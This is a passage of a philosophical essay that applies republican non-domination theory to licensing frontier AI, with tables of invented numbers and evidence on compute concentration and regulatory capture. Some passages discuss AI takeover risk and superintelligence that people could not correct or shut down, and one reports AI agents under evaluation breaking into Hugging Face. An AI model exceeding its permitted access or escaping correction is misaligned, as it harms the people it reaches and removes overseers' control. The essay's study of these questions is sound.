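For many policies the two measures seem likely to agree. A law against beating one's wife reduces both husbands' power and the number of beatings. Agreement is less obvious when the choice is between interference that is controlled and restraint that is not. Other things equal, a republican prefers an AI regulator that answers to courts and rejects a third of applications to one that answers to nobody and has approved them all. Someone counting prevention will prefer the unaccountable regulator if its officials can be trusted to go on approving, since developers there can do more. Carter could reply that unaccountable officials rarely stay so permissive, and that the rankings agree again once we allow for this. This may well be true, but the thesis then depends on how unchecked officials usually behave, and the benevolent master is by design an exception.

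If the thesis held, a promoter's work would be easier, because she could estimate how likely people are to be stopped from doing various things, for which there may be records, instead of how unchecked each power is. But Pettit wants more than this for the same reason he rejects the kindly master, so he would see the simpler measure as a loss.

### Whose domination counts

Lovett's principle counts the members of a society, present and future. The general's victims could live anywhere, and a sum limited to one country would leave most of them out. Such a sum would also let a government lower its total by subjecting foreigners, rather than its own citizens, to an unchecked power. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a state owes to outsiders, which the formula cannot settle.

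Companies and governments can be dominators in the sum. Republicans such as Pettit and Lovett hold the standard view that only agents, meaning beings or organisations that act on beliefs and desires, can dominate, so a market or a custom cannot be j. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses warehouses where an algorithm sets the workload and cuts the hours of anyone who falls behind, and where workers typically cannot contest its decisions. Critics of the standard view regard this as domination by a system. On the standard view, the company dominates the workers and the algorithm is its instrument.

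It is less clear whether a company can also be a victim of domination. Lovett's 2009 paper would allow it, because it defines domination as arbitrary power over dependent "persons or groups". If, as Pettit assumes, only the effect on a collective's members matters, then i in the formula always stands for a human being. Power over a company then adds to the sum only to the extent that it lets someone affect the choices of founders, employees, investors or customers.

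In any count that includes firms, a company's size or value does not matter in itself. An unchecked official's power over a firm worth billions might matter less than the same power over a village bakery, if the firm's staff could easily find similar work and the baker's family would lose its livelihood. Counting the firm as well as its members would count the same domination twice, so if an official can close a workshop owned by three partners, the count should be three victims.

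Pettit's assumption also means that only some members count for much. A founder who cannot publish her work or pursue her trade without an official's permission has a strong claim to be included in the sum. Someone whose pension fund holds a few shares in the company could lose a little money, but the official has hardly any power over her basic liberties. Measuring how far a large firm is dominated would therefore require assessing its people group by group, and most of them might score close to zero.

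## Comparing ways of controlling frontier AI by the domination they leave

A government that treats non-domination as a goal would judge a licence by the total domination it leaves, compared with the alternatives. For frontier AI, the sum has three terms:

D = private power + state power + (probability × size)

Private power is domination by developers and the firms around them. State power is domination by officials through their control of AI. The last term covers future domination. Its probability is the chance that, within ten years, somebody uses frontier AI to seize power or harm people on a vast scale, or an AI system does so itself. Its size is the domination that would follow. Adding the terms this way follows Lovett's expected sum, and other methods would weight them differently.

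### Four arrangements with invented numbers

Where no licence is required, developers can train and release models without asking for permission, as American and European law now generally allows. Under a bounded licence, developers need permission, but the law fixes the criteria, rejected applicants can appeal to a court, and the licensor's powers lapse after a few years unless the legislature renews them. Under a discretionary licence, the executive grants or refuses permission as it sees fit and need not give reasons. In a state project, one government laboratory builds the frontier systems, and nobody else is allowed to build them.

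The numbers in the table are inventions. They show how the sum works and are not estimates of anything.

| Arrangement | Private power | State power | Probability | Total if size is 400 | Total if size is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 30 | 5 | 10% | 75 | 45 |
| Bounded licence | 25 | 15 | 5% | 60 | 45 |
| Discretionary licence | 25 | 40 | 5% | 85 | 70 |
| State project | 5 | 60 | 4% | 81 | 69 |

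Each point here can be read as a million of the points used earlier for the farmhand, whose landlord's power to evict him came to 30 over ten years. On that scale, a hundred million people who each depended slightly on AI developers, at 0.3 of the smaller points per person, would add up to the 30 points of private power in the first row. A size of 400 would mean ten million people living for ten years under a power that scored 40 for each of them, which is somewhat worse than the farmhand's position.

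The numbers have no source, but there are reasons for the differences between the rows. A bounded licensor can make developers accept conditions that protect their customers, but courts never control officials completely. A discretionary licensor can also ask for favours, such as a change in what a popular model tells its users, so its power extends well beyond the applicants. A state project removes most private power but puts everyone who relies on a frontier model under the power of one office.

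At a size of 400, the bounded licence leaves the least domination. It adds 5 points of present domination compared with no licence (40 against 35), and each percentage point cut from the probability removes 4 points, so it leaves less domination than no licence only if it cuts the probability by more than 1.25 percentage points. The discretionary licence and the state project each bring present domination to 65, which is 30 points more than no licence, so each needs a cut of more than 7.5 percentage points. In the table, their cuts are only five and six percentage points.

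With a future harm of this size, neither of them could beat the bounded licence even by eliminating the danger, since 65 is more than 60. An advocate of strong executive control who accepted these numbers for present domination would have to argue that the future harm is larger.

If the size is 100, the bounded licence and no licence tie at 45, and below that no licence is best. Above 2,500 the state project is best, because its one-point advantage in probability outweighs its 25 extra points of present domination. A takeover of a country of about 62 million people would be enough to reach 2,500, at 40 points a head. If the whole world were at risk, present domination would hardly affect the total and the ranking would depend on tiny differences in probability, which is the same problem the measure had in the example of the retired general with his missiles.

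Giving present domination extra weight changes the result here, as it did for the valley's tenants. If it counts one and a half times, the cut the bounded licence needs rises from 1.25 to about 1.9 points. If it has absolute priority, having no licence is the best arrangement whatever the danger, because that arrangement has the lowest figure for present domination, 35.

### How much power developers have

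The best data on private power concern who owns the hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It tracked chip acquisitions by major owners and converted each type of chip into a common unit, based on its top speed at a simple kind of arithmetic. The conversion is rough because chips differ in how well they handle real work. The data also omit some owners, whose chips would lower the five firms' share if counted.

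These firms have power over the developers. According to Epoch AI, many AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on them for computing power. Some of the five also build competing models. Licensing developers would not change this, although it is a fairly clear case of some companies being at the mercy of others. But Epoch AI also finds that the top laboratories do not hold a lot of the existing AI computing power, so others could build models on the rest for now. The top laboratories' share may become much larger within a few years.

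On Lovett's account, concentrated ownership matters less if customers can easily leave, so open-weight models are important. Their developers publish the parameters a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the developer cannot take it back. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

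Comparisons between individual models are less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but Epoch's uncertainty ranges overlap (roughly 148 to 159 and 155 to 166). The lag was about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since then as a slight widening.

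A business whose supplier cuts it off can therefore move to a model about as good as the best one available a few months earlier. For many businesses that is a real way out, which is a reason to score private power lower than the concentration of hardware suggests. The reason is weaker for firms that have built their products around the details of one model, or that would have to rent machines from the same five companies to run an open model. Renting may also get harder. The brief summarises an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve AI models is growing three to four times a year, and demand about ten times. If there is a shortage, the owners of the chips can choose whom to serve.

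None of this shows how unchecked the developers' power is. A firm with a large market share may be under strict legal control, while a small one may be free to treat the few people who depend on it as it likes. The philosopher Jonne Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024) that when hospitals, banks, courts and public offices rely on AI systems, the people who develop and deploy those systems gain arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties. If a system wrongly passes over a patient for treatment, the patient may be unable to work and may find nobody who can be held accountable for the decision.

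In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) traces domination through AI to three sources: developers and deployers make the decisions, the systems are too opaque for anyone to assign responsibility, and wider social structures strengthen the developers and weaken everyone else. Maas adds that better explanations would not solve the problem. A dictator might tell his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them, but they would still have no means of stopping him. She wants the law to give citizens a say in how these systems are built and the power to make developers listen.

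Her account gives good reason to think that private power is above zero without a licence, but it doesn't show whether the figure should be 30 or 10. It also suggests that a frontier licence would lower the figure only modestly, because the hospital or benefits office decides how to use a system, and the licensor would have no authority over that decision. The system is often far from the frontier anyway. Some of these deployers are public bodies, so their power belongs in the state column.

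Leaving developers to regulate themselves does not reduce total domination either, since everybody else still relies on their goodwill, as the abstract of *Innovation and Domination* points out. The abstract also treats developers' freedom to innovate as a competing value and looks for regulation that would respect both that freedom and everybody else's non-domination. A properly controlled rule that takes options away from developers doesn't add to the total, so someone who cares about those options has to count their loss separately.

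### What licensing has done in other industries

A licence might increase private power if it protected the companies that already have one. In the worked example, the bounded licence lowers private power from 30 to 25. If it raised private power instead, its total at a size of 400 would stay below 75 until private power reached 40. So the case for the bounded licence can still hold if it entrenches the leading developers somewhat, as long as private power rises by less than a third.

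Economists and political scientists have studied licensing mostly in other fields. Djankov, LaPorta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, compared the number of procedures, the official time and the official cost required for a new firm to operate legally in 85 countries. Countries with heavier regulation had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their public and private goods were no better. More democratic and limited governments regulated entry more lightly.

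The study is evidence against the assumption that officials who control entry generally use that power to benefit the public. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the rules it covered applied to start-ups of every kind, most of which pose no danger, and because a comparison between countries cannot easily show whether the rules cause the corruption or corrupt governments write more rules. The study's last finding may even support the case for the bounded licence, since it suggests that the character of the government behind a permit matters as much as the permit.

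The approval of new medicines is a closer parallel, because the regulator examines one product at a time for safety. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator who learns about a product while it waits for approval and must decide when to stop learning and approve it. In the model, patients and other consumers put pressure on the regulator, and some groups are better organised than others. Producers are not organised, so they cannot capture the agency.

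Older and larger producers still do better. Firms that submit more products can expect faster and more likely approval, sometimes even when their reputation for safety is below the industry average. The first companies to offer a treatment for a disease can expect shorter waits than later ones, even when the later products are known to be better. Carpenter concludes that much of the evidence people usually cite for capture would look the same even if there were no capture.

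Approval times at the US Food and Drug Administration fit the prediction about early entrants. Among 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved, those that entered their market later took longer to approve. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with about 3.6 more months to approval. The data exclude drugs that the agency never approved, so they cannot show whether later entrants were also less likely to be approved.

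A 3.6-month delay would be serious in AI. It is nearly as long as the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, so a newcomer who waited that much longer than an established developer could release a model that was already out of date. It is unknown whether an AI licensor would cause the same delay. The pressure on a drug regulator comes partly from patients waiting for a first treatment, and there is no obvious equivalent among people waiting for a slightly better chatbot.

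A republican would count the domination differently depending on whether large developers capture the licensor or merely benefit from its decisions. If a large developer controls the licensor, it can use the licence as a form of private power backed by the state, though an appeal court would be some help. If the licensor merely learns faster about familiar applicants, no company controls it. The smaller laboratories still lose out, but they are not at the mercy of an agent who favours their rivals at will. Their complaint would be about unfairness, or about the private power that the larger companies keep as a result.

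The evidence therefore supports a private power figure for the bounded licence somewhat higher than the table's 25, but it does not show how much higher. There is even less evidence on state power. Studies of corruption and waiting times do not measure how freely officials could act against an applicant, and no democracy has run a frontier AI licensing office that could be studied. The gap between 15 and 40 in the table rests on the republican argument that appeals, published criteria and expiry dates restrain officials.

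### The chance of a takeover or mass misuse

The bounded licence needs to cut the probability by 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile, but there is no usable estimate of how far any licence would cut it. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so there is no past frequency to work from, and the 10 per cent in the table could as easily be 1 or 30. The evidence does show some ways a licence could make little difference.

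AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. A licensor that later changes its mind cannot take the weights back. The institute tested open models on specific hacking tasks and on simulated networks, and found that they trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It also noted that the open models' safeguards are easy to bypass.

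Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a similar lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another entry reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users.

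An American licensor could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its model. Suppose a licence prevents all misuse of closed models for some purpose, but open models from abroad make the same misuse possible seven months later. If the danger is the same in every month, the licence removes seven months of exposure out of 120. A ten-year risk of 10 per cent then falls by about 0.6 percentage points. That is less than half the reduction the bounded licence needs, which would take a delay of 15 months.

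However, the danger probably varies from month to month. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before the capability spreads. If most of the harm from a new capability would come in the first months, before anyone was ready, then preventing misuse in those months could remove much of the risk, provided defenders used the time well. But AISI has found that the gap is shrinking, which counts against relying on it.

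It also matters which models the law covers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models do not appear to cover open ones so far. A licence with the same gap would not apply to the models whose release cannot be undone. It could also give those models a commercial advantage, because customers could get them without waiting. Closing the gap has a drawback for a republican, though, because open models let a small business escape a developer's power. A licensor who kept them off the market would make misuse less likely but increase private power.

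An incident in July 2026 bears on how well developers control what they build. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for other developers. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because attackers can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast.

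The break-in shows that a leading developer can lose control of its systems during testing, which makes it hard to set the probability under the no-licence arrangement close to zero. Licensing would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. A licence that applies only to public release comes too late to prevent a failure during testing, so the licensor would also need authority over training and internal use, which would raise the figure for state power. A government laboratory would face the same containment problem, perhaps with fewer outsiders able to notice a failure.

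The probability also has to include people who deliberately use AI to take power, and this is how the state enters the last term. Recent republican work on this concerns influence over politics more than outright seizure of power. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that social media companies' algorithms already give their executives, and foreign parties, power over elections that voters cannot check. He thinks national laws leave these companies a great deal of room because they operate across borders and change faster than governments do. Maas reports that Francis Fukuyama and colleagues compare the power of the large technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table, which the wrong person might pick up.

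The comparison applies equally to a licensing office or a state laboratory. Anyone who has wanted to rule a country against its will has needed soldiers, police and clerks willing to carry out orders, and their refusal has been one of the checks that everyone else relied on. AI systems able to do their work would weaken that check, whether a company or a government controlled them. By the reasoning of Pettit's reply to the coalition problem, a general dominates the public only once he can count on his troops, but someone whose machines obey him could do so without anyone else's cooperation.

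The table may therefore understate the totals for the arrangements that give the executive most control. Suppose the discretionary licence halves the risk from private actors, to 5 per cent, but adds a three-point chance that an executive will use its hold over the developers to stay in power. The probability is then 8 per cent, and the total rises from 85 to 97. Adding three points for the state project raises its total from 81 to 93. The three points are invented, like the other figures in the table, but a promoter who leaves them out is assuming that only private actors are dangerous, which is an odd assumption for a republican.

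### What counts towards the size

There is even less evidence about the size of the harm than about the probability. The size depends on the same factors as any other domination score, but they have to be estimated for a power that does not yet exist. A takeover that courts and protesters reversed within a month might score very little, while one that its beneficiaries could defend indefinitely with obedient machines might outweigh everything else in the sum.

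Mass misuse raises a different difficulty, since much of the harm it does is not domination. If somebody used an AI system to make a disease that killed a million people, most of the loss would be their deaths, but a sum of domination would count only the attacker's power over them and perhaps the emergency powers that a government took afterwards. A government that cared only about minimising domination would, absurdly, have no objection to human extinction, which would bring the total to zero by leaving nobody to dominate.

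No republican theory has to say this. Pettit gives non-domination priority partly because it brings other goods with it, and dead people enjoy none of them. But anyone who puts mass death into the size term is no longer only counting domination but weighing it against other values. That is reasonable, and most defenders of AI licensing who worry about engineered diseases would want it. They should then say how many points of domination they would accept to save a life. If they leave the deaths out and still use 400, the whole 400 has to come from takeovers.

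### Whether an AI system could itself dominate people

So far the possible master has usually been a person, a company or a government, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it might be the machine. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers that had taken control might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than ours at nearly everything, try to ensure that it will be friendly. Sparrow argues that this would not save our freedom, because a friendly superintelligence would still have power over us, as a kind owner has over a pet.

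Sparrow considers several ways a friendly system might avoid dominating us. It might interfere only when that was in our interests, but a benevolent dictator does the same. It might ask what we wanted and carry out our wishes. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way as a tool, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can check it when its reasons don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that we could not overthrow a superintelligence, which is why they want it to be friendly.

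Sparrow's hardest case is a system that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree because the system could harm us if it wanted to. To be free, we would need a system that could not want to harm us. He doubts whether we could fix a system's desires in this way, and whether such a system would be an agent. Fixing them would also be dangerous if the system's idea of our interests were wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we have strong reason to stop the research that might produce it, though he grants that some circumstances might justify accepting the status of a pet.

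Luck (2024) tests the argument in *Freedom, AI and God* by replacing the machine with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices, would not be answerable to us and could not be overthrown. Nobody could pass the eyeball test with such a being. If Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist, so anyone who would be glad if God existed has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also questions the point about agency, since you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and this does not make you any less of an agent. He also asks whether losing freedom under such a being would be bad at all.

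The comparison will not trouble a republican who accepts that a God of this kind would be a master. But it shows how much weight Sparrow puts on the mere possession of power. It also has a basis in Pettit, who wrote in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Luck suggests that Pettit may have meant this only to stress how hard it is for human beings to hold power safely. On Pettit's definition, Sparrow has the stronger case that we would be dominated. The definition does not settle whether domination would be the worst thing about our situation, or whether the benefits would outweigh it.

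Hamilton describes a view of present AI systems opposed to his own emphasis, from the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot be dominating agents. They say government by algorithm might even reduce domination, because it would remove officials' discretion along with their moods and prejudices. But if a bank decides loans by algorithm, they add, citizens must have equal influence over the people who run it, and customers must be able to challenge the results. Otherwise the algorithm will pass on the will of its makers. Because of this condition, Hamilton thinks the two positions are compatible.

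This agrees with the standard republican view that the company dominates and the algorithm is its instrument, but that view is harder to apply when the makers lose control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not carrying out OpenAI's will in any ordinary sense. If they had wills of their own, they had the beginnings of arbitrary power over their victims. If they did not, the break-in was closer to an accident with a dangerous machine, and republicans would blame whoever was supposed to keep it contained. Whether goal-directed software is an agent in Pettit's sense is disputed, and the answer may depend on how steadily a system pursues its aims and whether it knows what it can do.

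Much of the comparison between arrangements does not depend on that dispute. No superintelligence exists, so on Pettit's distinction between existing and possible agents, none dominates anybody now. The superintelligence Sparrow describes belongs in the last term of the sum, with the probability and size of the domination it would cause. If he is right, making it friendly would not reduce that domination much.

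A licensor following this republican reasoning would have to test whether people could correct a system or switch it off if they disagreed with it. The licensor would also test, as much AI safety work does, whether the system intends harm or will follow its developers' values. Suppose that half of the 10 per cent risk in the table came from systems that would take control and treat people well. A licensor who could identify every hostile system and refused only those would cut the probability to 5 per cent. To cut it further, the licensor would also have to refuse friendly systems that nobody could overrule.

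## Why a state pursuing the goal would still bind itself by firm rules

A legislature can choose between licensing regimes by comparing how much domination each would leave, without letting the officials who run the chosen regime repeat the comparison in every case. Pettit's theory depends on this separation. He wants the state to promote non-domination, but he also wants its officials to follow rules that they may not break even when they judge that a breach would leave fewer people dominated. Critics doubt that these two views are compatible, and they often use criminal justice as their example because punishment is where a state most openly does to people what it forbids them to do to one another.

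### Punishing the innocent

Suppose a gang extorts money from shopkeepers in a town of 20,000, and a hundred people live at its mercy. The police cannot find the leaders, but they are holding a drifter who had no part in the extortion. A prosecutor has good reason to believe that the real leaders would flee if a court jailed him as the ringleader. One man would lose his liberty on an official's say-so, but a hundred people would regain theirs, so a state that wants as little domination as possible seems bound to frame him.

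Utilitarians have long faced a version of this case, but *Innocence Lost* argues that people who justify punishment by duty rather than by its results must also allow the state to punish the innocent in some extreme circumstances. The case is therefore more useful for examining how each theory explains the ordinary ban on framing people, and how far that explanation extends, than for refuting either theory.

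Pettit and the criminologist John Braithwaite offered a republican explanation in *Not Just Deserts* (1990), which defends a criminal justice system that maximises "dominion", their name for republican freedom. A person has dominion only if she is protected and can count on being protected. The prosecutor's sum leaves out this assurance. If courts will convict an innocent person whenever the calculation favours it, everyone in the town keeps their liberty only until it favours convicting them. The conviction might free a hundred people from the gang, but a practice of such convictions would leave all 20,000 without security against the courts.

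The purpose of punishment gives the state a further reason to bind itself. In *Republican Theory and Criminal Punishment* (1997), Pettit describes three kinds of damage that a crime does. The offender takes a dominating position over the victim, leaves the victim with fewer or harder undominated choices, and makes domination seem a threat to others like the victim. Punishment should undo this damage as far as possible. The drifter has done none of it, so his punishment has nothing to put right. Yet if the townspeople believe he is the ringleader, jailing him may calm their fears as well as jailing the right man would. The purpose of punishment therefore rules out framing him only if something is also wrong with giving officials that choice.

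### The discretion to calculate

Pettit had already defended the general idea in *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988). A right is supposed to hold even when a breach would do more good, so a consequentialist seems unable to recognise rights. Pettit answers this with the idea of dignity. *Rethinking Dignity* (Giselsson 2018) reports his view that a person has dignity when another agent "is not free to do to him whatever he wills". An agent cannot give people dignity while remaining free to do whatever seems best at the time, so an agent who wants people to have it must give up deciding case by case whether to respect them.

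Giselsson objects that Pettit leaves open what dignity rests on, and that his idea of it suits people who can consent or refuse better than it suits those who cannot. The objection is serious for a theory of human rights. It matters less for limits on prosecutors and regulators, since the same argument works with non-domination in place of dignity:

1. An agent who can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them.
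2. An official who may override people's liberties whenever he estimates that this will reduce total domination can interfere with them at will.
3. He therefore dominates everyone within his reach, including people whom he never decides to touch.
4. This domination belongs in the total that the state is trying to reduce, and because it falls on everyone, it will usually outweigh what the overrides would prevent.
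5. So a state that wants the least domination will deny its officials this permission and bind them to rules.

Step 2 holds even if an official may act only when the sum favours it, because that condition hardly stops him from acting at will. The result depends on how he scores a slave against a nervous tenant, and on how much weight he gives to present domination over future domination. A court could check his arithmetic, but it could not prove him wrong about either of these choices, because domination does not come in units that a court can inspect, like money. An official who picks his own weights can therefore justify nearly anything.

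Step 4 depends on rough magnitudes. Suppose the gang's power scores 5 a year for each of its hundred victims, which makes 500. If the prosecutor's permission to calculate scores only 0.05 for each of the 20,000 townspeople, it adds 1,000, and the state should withhold it. At 0.02 each, it would add 400, and the state should grant it. The argument establishes that the permission burdens everybody, but not how much.

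In his essay on non-consequentialism, Pettit distinguishes two reasons for binding the state. The first is that unbound power would corrupt even the most virtuous officials, so an unbound state would end up violating more rights than a bound one. The second is that a state which leaves even a fascist group alone gives citizens confidence that they do not live at its mercy. The corruption argument is a prediction about how officials behave, so a scrupulous official would be a counterexample to it. Step 3 doesn't depend on that prediction, because a scrupulous official who may weigh whether breaking a rule would better serve the goal is still a benevolent master. An AI licensor's honesty and expertise would therefore address only the worry about corruption.

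Pettit stresses that both reasons are about results. A libertarian who defends rights in either way has adopted a consequentialist view, because she now supports constraints only as far as they serve a goal. He adds that he does not favour a state that routinely harms some people to save others from worse harm by third parties, and that his reason is also consequentialist.

Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, explains how a single theory can contain both the goal and the rules. He says that consequentialism gives a criterion for judging whether a choice was right, which need not be the guideline people follow when they choose. A judge who never asks whether convicting an innocent person would reduce domination may therefore be doing exactly what a theory with the goal of reducing domination recommends.

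### Where the argument stops

Pettit's essay separates the question of why the state should treat some principles as constraints from the question of which ones. The discretion argument bears on the first. For the second, he thinks we have to compare the effects of different sets of rules. His example is property. Locke's natural rights, which Nozick took as his starting point, leave open what owners may do with their property and whether a group may own land in common. When Nozick discusses private ownership, he mentions that it puts resources in the hands of people who use them efficiently, and that it lets someone with a new idea try it without having to convince one small group. Pettit thinks it natural to choose between systems of property by looking at effects like these.

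He considers whether the rules could be chosen by contract instead. He concedes that if a people had actually bound itself to certain rules, that would be a reason of a different kind, but no people on record has made such a contract. He thinks hypothetical contracts, such as Rawls's agreement behind a veil of ignorance, do not help, because they recommend whichever principles would bring about the most fairness. This seems too quick. Someone who asks whether the drifter could reasonably reject a rule need not be trying to increase the amount of justifiability in the world, any more than someone who asks whether a proof is valid is trying to increase the amount of validity. Followers of Forst could use that test to select rules without adding up how much justifiability each rule would produce.

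For Pettit, though, the rules remain open to revision by the state that adopts them. If a legislature may rewrite them whenever its own calculations favour a change, it has the discretion that the officials lost. Pettit's constitutional conditions are meant to prevent this by making basic laws hard for a majority to change, but how hard they should be to change again depends on the effects.

The derivation also gives weaker protection in some cases, such as a breach that nobody would ever discover. A utilitarian may have to call a secret conviction harmless if the only harm is public alarm. The republican has a better answer, since people can be in someone's power without knowing it. But if the prosecutor already has unchecked means to frame the drifter, the town is already dominated, and using those means once adds a terrible injustice but not much more domination. The argument is therefore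 a strong reason to take the power away from her, but a weaker reason for her not to use it while she has it.

Pettit argues in his 2023 paper that respect is a good one person can give another only by acting out of a disposition of respect. If I let you make your own decisions only because it suits me, you get some benefit but not my respect. Likewise, a prosecutor who would frame a drifter whenever she was sure of secrecy does not respect the people she leaves alone, even if she never gets the chance to frame anyone. A state that counts respect among its goals would therefore want prosecutors who are not disposed to calculate in this way. But it could still consider whether to withhold respect from one person so that a hundred others get it from somebody else.

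A breach that could never be repeated is a harder case still, because step 4 relies on the insecurity reaching everyone, and the land commissioner has power only over the registrar. The reply has to be that a government that may pick out any citizen for such treatment, whenever this would reduce domination overall, dominates all its citizens. That reply is good if the government has a standing power to make such appointments, but poor if the constitution allowed only this one. Real constitutions rarely guarantee that such an appointment can't be repeated, so the reply will usually hold, but it makes the registrar's protection depend on a fact about constitutions.

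Some breaches of the rules would have decisive effects, such as one that would stop a coup. The harm that discretion does to everyone is large but finite, so a big enough gain outweighs it. Nozick thought his own exception for catastrophes differed from a consequentialist's smooth dependence on results. Pettit's view does have that smooth dependence, although it applies to the rules and not to each decision. In *Types of Intuition*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes what many people will find missing from such a view. He grants that strict legal protections can be justified more or less plausibly by their long-term harms and benefits. But he says that bans on torture, for example, first strike us as limits on what may be done to people, before we weigh any consequences.

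### When most people have nothing to fear

The published criticism of Pettit's theory of criminal justice concentrates on people whom the majority does not identify with. The penal theorists Ashworth and von Hirsch, in *Desert and the Three Rs* (1993), argue that the aim of maximising dominion does not by itself produce adequate limits of fairness. Potential victims are likely to outnumber offenders, so adding up everyone's dominion favours harsh sentences. Since dominion includes a sense of safety, harsh sentences could raise the total by making people feel safer, even if they prevented no crime.

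Pettit had answered that everyone is a potential convict as well as a potential victim. Ashworth and von Hirsch accept that this might work against lowering the standard of proof, because any citizen could then fear a wrongful conviction. But if the state instead imposed much longer sentences on repeat or violent offenders, ordinary citizens would not see themselves in those groups and would have no particular reason to worry. The argument from shared insecurity therefore gives these offenders little protection against excessive sentences, though it protects innocent people from wrongful conviction quite well.

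Ashworth and von Hirsch give another example in reply to Pettit's proposal that sentences should secure recognition of the wrong, recompense for the victim and reassurance for the community. One offender commits a minor crime but is defiant, poor and likely to reoffend, and has a vindictive victim. Another commits a serious crime but apologises, has plenty of money and has a forgiving victim. Pettit's three aims all support a harsher response to the minor crime. Braithwaite and Pettit set upper limits on punishment, but Ashworth and von Hirsch found those limits too vague to help much.

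A republican can reply that a judge with open-ended power over offenders dominates them whether or not anyone else is worried, and that this domination counts. It does, but the judge dominates only a few people, and the security of many may outweigh that. One solution is to add a principle from outside the goal. Tasioulas, in *Punishment and Repentance* (2006), discusses mixed theories, in which the state pursues good results but may not punish the innocent or punish the guilty disproportionately. In a chapter of *Philip Pettit* (Derpmann and Schweikard 2016), Grafe, Hachmann and Sabuga raise two problems for what they call Pettit's "value-monistic" consequentialism, which relies on a single value. Pettit replies to his critics in the same volume. If he adopted a mixed theory, he would need a justification for the added ban that the goal does not provide.

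This matters for licensing because AI developers are in some ways more like repeat offenders than like the drifter. Few people expect ever to apply for permission to train a frontier model, and many would feel safer if a tough official could refuse it at will. An argument for binding the licensor therefore has to count the insecurity of people exposed through the developers as well as that of the developers themselves. These people include customers and users whose models an official could get changed by pressuring the company.

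### Remedies that must not dominate more than they cure

In discussing whether a republican state may promote particular ways of life, Lovett and Whitfield derive some constraints directly from the principle of minimising domination. They argue that a state trying to reduce domination in private and economic life must not expand its own arbitrary powers so far that it introduces more domination than it removes. It also must not favour some ways of life so strongly that people who do not fit in become outcasts, whom private masters can easily exploit. They think it plausible that both constraints rule out a state that encourages active citizenship and discourages every other way of life. A state that encouraged active citizenship but discouraged only lives spent dominating others could satisfy both.

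The limit on state power is a comparison of totals, although Lovett and Whitfield call it a side-constraint. It would let a government create an unchecked office that removed more domination than it added, so it would not protect the registrar. It still requires anyone proposing a remedy to count the domination the remedy itself creates, which enthusiasts for strong regulation tend to leave out. The worked totals for AI licensing did this by counting the state power each regime created against it.

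Their concern about outcasts also applies to AI. If a licensing office openly preferred large, cooperative laboratories, investors and cloud providers might all refuse to deal with outside researchers whom the office disliked. Those researchers would then have to work for one of the favoured companies on whatever terms it offered, so the office would have created private domination without giving anyone an order.

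### What a licensing statute would entrench

These arguments support four limits that a licensor could not waive, and that a passing majority in the legislature should find hard to repeal.

The statute should publish the criteria for a licence. Horder (2021), in *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty*, quotes Pettit's view that a free person must be able to "call the law out" against anyone who interferes, officials included. He points out that this is hard to do when what the law permits depends on an official's own assessment. An applicant can show that she met a test for, say, protecting the model from theft only if the test is published.

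Horder, however, thinks Pettit's ideal is naive about how modern states work. Even criminal law often needs terms such as "reasonable", and democracies usually make discretion acceptable by shaping it and exposing it to scrutiny, not by removing it. In England, people who want help to die are in prosecutors' power, because they have to hope that prosecutors will not charge the helper. But judges have given guidance on how prosecutors should decide, and the public has argued about it. Horder doubts that prosecuting every case, or legalising the practice without restriction, would be better. A licensor of frontier AI will face dangers that nobody listed when the statute passed, so some judgement is unavoidable. On Horder's approach, the licensor would follow a published policy while staying open to unusual cases. A republican could accept this if the licensor had to give reasons for departing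 from the policy and someone else could overrule its decisions.

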